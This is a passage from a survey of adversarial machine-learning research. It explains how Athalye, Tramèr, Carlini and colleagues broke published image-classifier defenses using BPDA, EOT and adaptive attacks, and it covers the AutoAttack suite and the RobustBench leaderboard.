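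Dhillon and colleagues' defense, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off units in every layer of the network and tends to keep the most active ones. A unit that accounts for a share $p$ of its layer's activity stays on with probability $q = 1-(1-p)^r$, where $r$ controls how many units survive. The defense divides the surviving values by $q$ to keep the layer's average output the same. Dhillon and colleagues tested it only with attacks that take a single step along the gradient, which are a poor test of a randomised network because that step is based on one random draw.

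Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step. They also had to limit the size of the gradients, which exploded whenever $q$ was close to zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% with a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% with a budget of 0.031.

### Vanishing or exploding gradients and reparameterisation

Other defenses run a long computation on each image before classifying it. To differentiate through such a computation, the attacker multiplies the slopes of all its steps. A thousand slopes of 0.9 multiply to about $10^{-46}$ and a thousand slopes of 1.1 to about $10^{41}$, neither of which is useful in an attack.

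PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, to change each input pixel by pixel into a more probable image nearby. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and considered an attack on the whole system too difficult because of its vanishing gradients and the computation required. Athalye and colleagues avoided the vanishing gradients with BPDA. Since PixelDefend's output stays close to its input, they treated the cleaning step as the identity when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 9%. The attack still took a lot of computation, so they tested 500 images rather than the full 10,000.

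Reparameterisation is an alternative for defenses that move every input onto some set of acceptable images. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, choosing an $h$ that has a usable gradient and produces only images already in the set. The defense $g$ then has nothing to correct:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

The attacker can search over $z$ using the gradient of $f(h(z))$, which does not involve $g$. This method was used against Defense-GAN, the seventh of the obfuscated defenses.

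### Claimed and re-measured accuracy

The table lists all nine defenses. The claimed figures come from the original papers, as reported by Athalye's team, and every row is for the defense without added adversarial training. The two ℓ2 budgets are adjusted for image size, so they are not comparable with the ordinary ℓ2 distances quoted for distillation and the ten detectors.

| Defense | Data | Budget | Claimed accuracy | Re-measured accuracy |
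|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | none (not proposed as a defense) | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.005 | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | no figure given | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
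| Defense-GAN | MNIST | ℓ2, 0.005 | over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The two claims that held were both for forms of adversarial training. The cascade version, by Na and colleagues, adds adversarial examples generated on one network to the training data of another, and the robustness claimed for it was low.

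Carlini anticipated the objection that several defenses had more than one part and that the team had broken each part separately. The objection is fair for the defense by Guo and colleagues, who had also combined their alterations. For two other defenses, Athalye and colleagues tested the combination with adversarial training. PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained network, and thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone.

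### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, set out to make networks less linear. Goodfellow, one of the four researchers, had earlier argued that near-linear behaviour was the main cause of adversarial examples. Their defense replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, like the rising column of a thermometer. With $l$ levels, the $k$-th entry is

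$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ten-level thermometer encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.031 can raise 0.66 to 0.691, which has the same code, or 0.69 to 0.721, which adds a seventh 1. A small change therefore either leaves the code the same or flips a whole entry, so an ordinary gradient attack cannot be run on the code.

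Buckman's team wrote an attack for thermometer-encoded inputs, called logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). LS-PGA reduced a thermometer-encoded network's accuracy to 50%. The team also used LS-PGA to generate the examples for adversarial training, and the resulting network kept 79.16% accuracy.

Their own results suggested that something was wrong. Adversarial examples computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the thermometer-encoded network's accuracy to 67%, while LS-PGA, with full access to that thermometer-encoded network, left it at about 80%.

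For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump in the code with a ramp:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

Rounding the ramp up to the next whole number gives the thermometer code, so the two functions are similar enough for the attack to use the real code in the forward pass and the ramp's slope in the backward pass. That slope is 1 for every level the value has passed. With half the usual budget, this attack cut the accuracy of the thermometer-coded network without adversarial training from 50% to 1%. With the full budget, it cut accuracy to 0%, the same as for a network with no defense.

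The adversarially trained version reached 80% accuracy under LS-PGA, which confirmed the published result. Under BPDA it fell to 30% (an early version of the study gave 20%). Adversarial training without the encoding scored 47% under attack, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to fool. This was probably because the network had learned to resist LS-PGA, a weak attack, instead of the stronger PGD attack used in ordinary adversarial training.

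In October 2018 another team broke thermometer encoding in a different way. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) computed adversarial examples on up to four substitute networks.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues added a random step before the classifier. It rescales a 299×299-pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels on each side, then places it at a random position in a 331×331 square and fills the rest with black pixels. The combinations of size and position give each image about 12,500 possible versions. Xie and colleagues expected this step to destroy the fragile pattern of an adversarial change but leave natural images recognizable.

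They tested three attacks. One ignored the random step, one assumed a single fixed size and position, and the strongest looked for a change that worked on a small set of fixed patterns. The strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images that the network had originally classified correctly. They considered an attack over many more patterns but called it "computationally impossible" and thought the search might not converge.

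The attack was possible because EOT does not have to try all 12,500 versions. It draws a few new ones at each step. A change tuned to a small, fixed set can exploit quirks of those patterns and fail on the rest. Drawing new versions penalises such changes, just as a classifier generalises better when trained on varied images than on a few.

Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% with a budget of 0.031. They counted an image as broken only if the defended network mislabelled it in all ten attempts, so a single correct label counted as a success for the defense.

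They also rejected the computing time an attack takes as a measure of robustness. A defense that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust, and none of the defenses they studied slowed the attacker by more than a few seconds. In their view, computing time might count only if the time needed for an attack grew exponentially faster than the time needed to run the classifier, as it does for a cipher with a well-chosen key.

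### Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that look like its training data. Its generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. To classify an input $x$, Defense-GAN searches from several random starting points for the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, then gives $G(z)$ to the classifier instead of $x$. If an attacker alters an image of a 7, the classifier should receive the nearest clean 7.

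Samangouei and colleagues attacked their own defense by differentiating through the whole search. They put no limit on how much the attack could change an image, yet it fooled their most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and their strongest less than 5%. Athalye's team took these low rates as evidence that the long search had ruined the gradients, since an attacker with no limit can always replace one digit with another.

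Athalye and colleagues reparameterised the problem and searched for adversarial images among those that the generator can produce:

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

The attack on Defense-GAN searches for a $z$ whose generated image $G(z)$ is close to the original but misclassified. As in Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack, its objective has two terms, one that keeps the change small and one that rewards a wrong label. If Defense-GAN's own search were perfect, it would find the attacker's $z$ and pass $G(z)$ to the classifier unchanged. The attack succeeded every time, in under a minute per image. The average ℓ2 distance from the original was about 2.1, or 1.46 times the 1.45 needed to fool an undefended network.

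These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its imperfect search usually returns an image slightly different from the attacker's, which the classifier gets right. Athalye's team then used BPDA, treating the search as the identity function. This reduced accuracy to 55%, so they called Defense-GAN only partially broken.

Even the successful attacks needed large changes to the images, up to 0.0051 on the paper's scale, or about 4 in ordinary ℓ2 distance. In Carlini and Wagner's 2017 tests of detectors, people began to notice something wrong with a digit at a distance of about 3.8.

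Defense-GAN's remaining robustness comes from errors in its search rather than from the idea behind the defense, so improving the search would make the first attack work. Ilyas and colleagues independently developed nearly the same attack and then strengthened the defense with adversarial training. Athalye's team did not test that version.

### Five warning signs

Most of these failures had left traces in the original papers. Athalye and colleagues described several results that suggest masked gradients, and researchers later used five of them as a checklist:

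1. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative attacks. An iterative attack can do everything that a one-step attack can, so if it does worse, its search has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks, as with thermometer encoding.
3. Attacks with no limit on the change fail on some images. LID and Defense-GAN both showed this sign.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. The suggested test is to try 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
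5. A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

None of these results can reflect real robustness, because an attacker with more information, more steps or a larger perturbation budget cannot be weaker than one with less. The signs are easy to check, often from the published numbers alone. Reviewers have not always checked them, even years later. Carlini (2024) complained in *yet another broken defense* that a top conference had accepted a paper with impossible claims, and he broke its defense by changing a single line of code.

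Athalye's team wrote that every gradient-masking defense they knew of showed at least one of the signs, but warned that the signs might not cover every case. Other researchers still began to treat the absence of all the signs as proof that a defense did not mask gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did this and uses a defense from one of them as a counterexample.

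### A defense that passed the checklist

The defense is parametric noise injection, which Rakin, He and Fan proposed in 2019. It adds random noise to values inside the network, such as its weights:

$$\tilde{v}_i = v_i + \alpha_i \cdot \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $v_i$ is the original value, $\eta$ is random noise with the same spread as the values it is added to, and $\alpha_i$ sets the strength of the noise. The network learns $\alpha_i$ during adversarial training. Rakin and colleagues had reported that the defense showed none of the five signs of obfuscated gradients.

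Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 100 of the ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. They attacked it with ten steps of PGD, restarting five times per image and keeping the strongest result. They then repeated the attack with EOT, averaging each gradient over 25 draws of the noise. The table gives accuracy for a budget of 4/255, with one noise strength for each layer's weights.

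| Test | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 78.12% | 82.02% |
| One-step attack | 61.72% | 71.24% |
| PGD | 50.94% | 60.60% |
| PGD with EOT | 50.94% (nothing to average) | 44.50% |

Under ordinary PGD the noise seems to add nearly ten points of robustness, but under EOT the noisy network does worse than the plain one. Popovic and colleagues varied where they added the noise and how finely they tuned its strength, used two budgets, and repeated the experiment on a transformer. In all 16 noisy configurations, PGD with EOT left accuracy below that of the matching network without noise. The gap on the transformer was only one to two points, but there they averaged only five draws per step.

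The checklist probably also missed the problem because the noise made every gradient less accurate but not useless. PGD still beat the one-step attack (60.60% against 71.24%), so the first sign was absent. If a noisy gradient is roughly right on average, more steps and a larger budget will still help the attacker, and the other signs will probably be absent too. The checklist catches attacks that fail badly enough to put the results in an impossible order, but a defense that weakens every gradient attack by ten points doesn't change the order.

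The experiment covers only one defense, and Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper for the claim that it passed the checklist. Still, one counterexample is enough to refute the idea that passing the checklist rules out gradient masking. They recommend adding EOT to the tests for any defense that uses randomness, and they warn that some masked gradients may go undetected even with EOT.

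## Thirteen defenses in 2020 that had already been tested against adaptive attacks

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defenses whose inventors tested them with adaptive attacks before publishing rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team then attacked thirteen recent defenses and found every one weaker than its inventors had reported.

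This was a harder test of the field than the 2018 study. The defenses broken in 2018 had mostly been tested with attacks that did not suit them, so there was reason to hope that better testing would fix the problem. By 2020 most inventors had tried to break their own defenses and failed. Athalye's team had to develop BPDA for the 2018 study, but Tramèr and colleagues used only published tools, which the inventors could have used too.

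Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was how researchers designed their tests. Many had taken an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense and reused it without adapting it to their own defense. The team suspected that papers like its own earlier ones were partly responsible, because these usually present only the attack that worked. In this paper, they also described their first guesses and failed attempts.

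"Nearly all" is a little generous for the thirteen themselves. By the team's own account, four of the papers contained no explicit adaptive attack.

### Choosing the thirteen

Tramèr and colleagues considered only defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and if two seemed likely to fail in the same way, the team took one. Because the set was chosen this way, unlike the near-complete list from 2018, breaking all thirteen does not give a failure rate for the whole field. But the team reports no selection by result, and the paper covers every defense they initially chose, including a few that turned out to fail in similar ways.

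The team obtained the source code for all thirteen defenses. Twelve protect image classifiers and one protects a speech recogniser. All were said to be robust against a white-box attacker, and the team kept to the threat model stated for each.

The study gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under both the old and the new attacks for seven of the defenses. The budget is 8/255 or 0.031 in every row except ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

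| Defense | Idea | Earlier attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keep only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting output codes | Give each class a long binary code | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Train several networks to differ | 48% | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Train towards a fixed target point for each class | 24% | under 0.5% |
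| ME-Net | Delete random pixels and reconstruct the image | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | Blend the input with other images | 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Train one hardened detector per class | 55% | 37% |

Some of the final accuracies are well above zero, but Tramèr and colleagues were not trying to reach zero. Mixup inference kept 43.9% accuracy, but the same adversarially trained network scored 42.5% without any blending, so the defense added almost nothing. Its inventors had run several attacks that each ignored the blending, then averaged the resulting changes. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients over random blends at every step.

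### k-Winners-Take-All

An ordinary network layer sets its negative values to zero and passes on the rest. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) instead has each layer pass on only its *k* largest values and set the others to zero. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, *k* was a tenth of the layer's size.

Suppose a layer passes on only the larger of two values, 2.00 and 1.99. If a tiny change to the image makes them 2.00 and 2.01, it passes on the second instead. The next layer multiplies the two by different weights, so its input jumps although the image has hardly changed. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer, even small changes to the image will almost certainly cross such a jump. They wanted to make the gradient undefined, whereas earlier defenses had only hidden it. They doubted that BPDA could help an attacker,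 because they knew of no smooth function close to theirs, and the errors of any substitute would build up from layer to layer.

Xiao and colleagues tested the defense with four gradient attacks and with images transferred from another network. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 50.7% accuracy (Tramèr and colleagues cite 50.0%), compared with 43.6% for the same adversarially trained network with ordinary layers. Xiao and colleagues also checked for one of the 2018 warning signs and reported that black-box attacks did no better than white-box ones.

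That check was weak because Xiao and colleagues' only black-box attacks used transferred images, and none queried the defended network. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can hardly disprove a claim of 50% accuracy. Xiao and colleagues' gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts.

Tramèr's team first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the network's margin for the correct label along one random direction and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient was accurate on each flat stretch but didn't show how the margin changed beyond it. Comparing the margin at points several stretches apart can show the overall trend.

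The final attack therefore estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random changes to the image with a typical size of 8/255. This resembles EOT, although the defense has no randomness. After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0.16% for the version with adversarial training and 0% for the version without it, for which Xiao and colleagues had claimed 13.1%. The new layers had thus removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training gives on its own.

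### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector that needs only the classifier's logits. It adds random noise to the image and checks how much the logits move, on the assumption that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary images. If $y$ is the predicted class and $i$ any other class, let $m_i(x) = z(x)_y - z(x)_i$ be the lead of $y$ over $i$. Up to a rescaling, the detector computes how much of this lead the noise removes:

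$$m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[m_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

The defense rejects the image if the drop exceeds a threshold for any class $i$. The reported detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 71.4% at a budget of 8/255.

Both standard attacks failed, PGD because it made the wrong label's lead too large and Carlini and Wagner's because it made the lead too small. Suppose noise cuts an ordinary image's lead from 10 to 9, and the detector rejects drops above 3. PGD keeps increasing the wrong label's lead, perhaps to 40, and noise cuts it to 20. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change to the image, so it stops as soon as the wrong label is ahead, perhaps by 0.1, and noise leaves it 6 behind. Both drops exceed 3, so the detector rejects both images.

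Roth and colleagues had also combined PGD with EOT, averaging over the noise. This makes the wrong label survive noise better but does not stop PGD from giving that label an abnormally large lead. An attacker needs an image with both an ordinary lead and an ordinary response to noise.

The simplest way to get one is to copy an ordinary image. Tramèr and colleagues picked an unaltered image $x_t$ of another class and used PGD to make the altered image's logits match it, by minimising

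$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images. A more compute-intensive version of the detector, which uses ten kinds of noise and thousands of extra classifications per image, caught 10%. When the team averaged the matching objective over the noise, the detector caught none, even though it wrongly rejects some ordinary images. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently published a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019).

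Logit matching might fail if the detector protected an adversarially trained classifier, because it is hard to make such a network's logits match those of another class. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the detector would work with such a classifier.

### Error-correcting output codes

An error-correcting code adds spare bits to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some bits flip. A classifier with ten classes normally has one output per class, so its target for the first class is 1000000000 and for the second 0100000000, and any two targets differ in only two places. In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, Verma and Swami instead gave each class a code of 16, 32 or 64 bits, chosen so that any two codes differ in half their places. Four networks that shared no weights each predicted a quarter of the bits, and the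 classifier picked the class whose code matched best. An attacker would have to flip many bits at once, across separate networks.

With 32 bits, the classifier scored 57.4% on CIFAR-10 under PGD at a budget of 0.031, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Verma and Swami also plotted accuracy against the budget and found nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5 on MNIST. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with that budget can turn all ten digits into the same grey square by setting every pixel to 0.5, which limits any classifier to about 10% accuracy. The 40% score therefore shows that the attack missed adversarial examples.

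Verma and Swami themselves gave the grey square as the reason accuracy starts to drop sharply at a budget of 0.5. But because accuracy fell to near zero at larger budgets, they took the plot as "crucial evidence" that the defense did not mask its gradients. NeurIPS accepted the paper, and the meta-reviewer called the results "very promising" (NeurIPS meta-review, 2019).

Tramèr and colleagues found the likely cause in the code. A sigmoid function squeezed each network's outputs into the range from 0 to 1, the program took their logarithm and applied a softmax, and the attack's loss then took another logarithm. These steps together lose precision badly, much as the softmax did in defensive distillation. They removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm, and used Carlini and Wagner's logit-based loss. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 20% at a perturbation size of 0.031.

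To lower accuracy further, they targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, started from five different random points, and kept any image that fooled the classifier along the way rather than only the last one. This brought accuracy under 5%. The comparable figure from Verma and Swami is 57% at the same budget, since the 40% came from a different dataset.

### A generative classifier with one important part

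A generative classifier estimates how probable an image is under each label, whereas most classifiers estimate how probable each label is for a given image. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma proposed a generative classifier called deep Bayes in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018). They expected it to resist many attacks if adversarial examples lie away from the region where natural images occur.

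For each label, the classifier draws ten random lists of numbers, $\eta$, from a distribution that depends on the image and that label. It uses each list to reconstruct the image and predict the label, then computes

$$\text{score} = -L_{\text{image}} - L_{\text{label}} + \log p(\eta) - \log q(\eta)$$

$L_{\text{image}}$ is the error in the reconstructed image and $L_{\text{label}}$ the error in the predicted label. The last two terms compare how probable $\eta$ is in general with how probable it is for this image and label. The classifier combines the ten scores into one logit per label, and a detector rejects images whose final probabilities look unusual.

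The inventors attacked all of this at once and failed to break it. As with the error-correcting codes, the defense kept some accuracy even at unreasonably large perturbation budgets, such as 0.5 on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues weren't surprised, since a search that has to balance several loss terms under heavy randomness often fails.

Their own early attempts, with more PGD steps and more random draws, failed too. They then tried thousands of random changes per image, and the MNIST model's accuracy fell below 50%. This worked because the classifier's scores varied so much between runs that it mislabelled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier mislabelled it.

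To find a less trivial attack, the team compared the four terms. Three of them were nearly the same for every label, so the prediction depended almost entirely on the fourth, the label error. PGD on that term alone, averaged over 100 random draws, cut the classifier's accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector caught only 20% of these images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although the attack was not designed to evade it.

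The CIFAR-10 version was also weak because its input was a set of features, the values that an inner layer of an ordinary image network computes from the image. The team altered each image until its features matched those of an unaltered image from another class. Everything computed from the features then looked normal, and the attack beat the classifier and detector every time. On MNIST the altered images worked 90% of the time, but holding the classifier's random numbers constant raised this to 100%, so the remaining failures came from the classifier's randomness.

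### Simple attacks on complicated defenses

Several lessons recur in the study, including the need to target the part of the defense that matters. The general lesson is to keep the attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent and add a component only when a simpler attack fails. Each added component can introduce errors, and a simple attack is easier to diagnose when it doesn't work.

Hu and colleagues' defense, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, rejects an image if noise changes the network's output too much, or if a gradient attack needs too many steps to change its label. An adversarial example must therefore be neither too close to the boundary between two labels nor too far from it. Hu and colleagues had tested the defense with a sum of four loss terms, two of which had no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial example that the network labelled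 with high confidence, then used binary search along the straight line between it and the original image to find a point that passed both checks. They moved towards the original when the point was too far from the boundary, and towards the adversarial example when it was too close. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced accuracy to 0%, and the defense detected none of the attacks.

An attack should also include the whole defense wherever possible. Bafna and colleagues defended a classifier by compressing each image first, but tested this only on adversarial examples made for the classifier alone. They claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels, though other researchers had found that changing 25 is enough to alter what people see. Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing ℓ0 attack through the compression and the classifier together, which took little work because the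 compression was already differentiable. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 for an undefended network.

An attack with a suitable loss can still overstate a defense's robustness if the search stops too early. Pang and colleagues had attacked their ensemble of diverse networks with many methods, but three of the main ones were close variants of each other. Each ran for 10 steps of a tenth of the perturbation budget, so a pixel value could reach the edge of the budget only if every step pushed it the same way. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and adding three restarts lowered it to 7%. A different kind of search, repeated a few times, then lowered accuracy to 0%. It starts from a heavily altered image that the network already mislabels and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.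 This method did not exist when Pang and colleagues published, but the larger steps, longer runs and restarts required no new techniques.

Yang and colleagues tested and adversarially trained ME-Net with an attack that used BPDA to get past its reconstruction step but did not average over the random choice of deleted pixels. Averaging over 40 choices at each step cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from 50% to 32%, while adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network over 40%. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training was probably too weak. ME-Net did have some merit, since even with the reconstruction removed, the team attacking it could not get the accuracy of the underlying classifier below 10%, although that classifier had never trained on adversarial examples.

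### A loss whose best value is a failed attack

Gradient masking makes the search for a high-loss image fail. Tramèr and colleagues describe a deeper problem, in which the attack maximizes the wrong loss. They call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can return an image that the model still classifies correctly.

Yin and colleagues' asymmetrical adversarial training provides an example. One version has a detector $h_i$ for each class, and the class with the highest detector score wins, provided that this score exceeds a threshold. To attack it, Yin and colleagues maximised the highest score among the wrong classes:

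$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$$

Suppose the image shows a cat and the detector scores are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for frog. Within the budget, the attacker can reach only two other sets of scores:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Frog | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | cat |
| Altered image A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 | cat |
| Altered image B | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 | dog |

A perfect search picks image A, because its loss of 7 is the highest available. The attack then fails, even though image B would have succeeded. More steps or restarts would not help, since the search has already found the highest loss.

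The remedy is to choose a target class $t$ and maximise its lead, $h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x')$. With dog as the target, A's lead is 7 − 9 = −2 and B's is 6 − 4 = 2, so the search picks B. Once the target is safely ahead, the attack raises the target's score further to clear the threshold. Tramèr and colleagues ran this for each wrong class and kept the best result. At a 5% false-alarm rate, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, slightly below that of ordinary adversarial training.

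In the other version of the defense, an ordinary classifier picks the label and only that label's detector checks the image. Yin and colleagues' attack raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes, but that score might come from the detector for a class the classifier had not picked. An attack that targeted the same class in both the classifier and the detector cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

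Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defense to survive because its inventors seemed to have done everything right. They doubt that a better attack would lower its accuracy much further, since the defense is simple and doubling the attack's steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They acknowledge that they are judging from experiments and have no proof.

An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks, so an attacker has to fool only two. Tramèr and colleagues maximised the error of the three networks' average prediction, knowing that this loss was inconsistent with the majority vote, and cut accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. The original EMPIR paper had reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, more than three times as large.

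### The claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks

No single attack would have broken all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people must design adaptive attacks by hand. They stated an informal "no-free-lunch theorem" that, for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. They urged researchers not to use their attacks as templates, and to treat tests against any earlier attack, even one that was adaptive for another defense, as only a basic check.

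Their evidence included results from AutoAttack, an automated tool by Croce and Hein (2020) that runs a fixed set of varied attacks. It had been tested on four of the same defenses, and on two of them it succeeded only partially, while the hand-made attacks broke both completely. It also could not be applied directly to many of the other defenses, such as those that detect and reject altered images.

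This is good evidence against relying on any fixed set of attacks, but weaker evidence against a program that examines a defense and builds an attack to fit it. The informal theorem does not rule out such a program. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that automated part of this work and found clearly stronger attacks than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defenses. AI agents have since written attacks fitted to particular defenses too.

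Tramèr and colleagues contacted the team behind each defense before publishing their attacks and offered to share code or adversarial examples. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed that the results were accurate, and the other did not reply.

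## Standard attack suites and the image defenses broken since

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people must fit each attack to its defense by hand. That same year, Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a single fixed test for every defense, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines could measure robustness incorrectly, and they blamed the need to retune the attacks for each new defense.

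### Four attacks with fixed settings

AutoAttack combines four attacks, two of which are variants of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size chosen by the researcher, and a bad choice can make a weak defense look strong. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far.

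The two variants use different losses. One is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient vanishes when the logits are very far apart, as in defensive distillation. The other is a new loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, $w$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. If the correct class has a logit of 12 and the next two have 9 and 4, the loss is −3/8. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the loss at −3/8, so large logits alone cannot make its gradient vanish. AutoAttack uses a version of this loss that targets one wrong label at a time.

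The other two attacks already existed. FAB searches for the smallest alteration to an image that changes the model's prediction. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random alterations, reads the model's scores and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, for up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein used the same fixed settings for all datasets, models and distance measures, so the user has nothing to tune. Each gradient attack takes 100 steps per run, and FAB and the DLR attack each try nine wrong labels.

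AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of its four attacks fools the model. Combining them matters because each attack fails badly on some defenses. On a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues published in 2020, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 89.48%, while the DLR attack lowered it to 0%. On Xiao and colleagues' k-Winners-Take-All network, FAB did not fool the model on any image, and Square Attack did best, lowering accuracy to 20.44%. All four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%.

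Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without randomness, 48 scored lower than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points and 8 by more than 30. One MNIST defense fell from 64.25% to 0%. On the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the model's developers had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Nine randomised models also scored lower than reported when Croce and Hein adapted the suite to average over the randomness.

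Adversarially trained networks lost much less; the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. A result on MNIST suggests that AutoAttack can come close to a network's true robust accuracy. One network was proven to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so no attack within the same perturbation budget could have lowered the figure by more than 0.64 points. Croce and Hein nevertheless described AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, not the ultimate attack.

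### RobustBench and its rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, it is still the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves, at fixed perturbation budgets such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. A new entry needs a publicly available paper, and its developers must share the trained weights with the maintainers but need not make them public. The leaderboard can list an entry as unverified until the maintainers receive the weights.

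A model must also have gradients that are not zero in general, give the same output every time for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while it classifies. These conditions exclude many of the defenses broken since 2018: thermometer encoding and Guo and colleagues' input transformations have zero gradients, ME-Net's output is random, and Defense-GAN runs an optimisation loop to find a matching image for each input. Croce and colleagues argued that such features often stop standard attacks without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably across them. Exclusion therefore means only that the suite cannot measure a defense reliably. Croce and colleagues admitted that the rules could bias the leaderboard and promised to lift them if a reliable test appeared.

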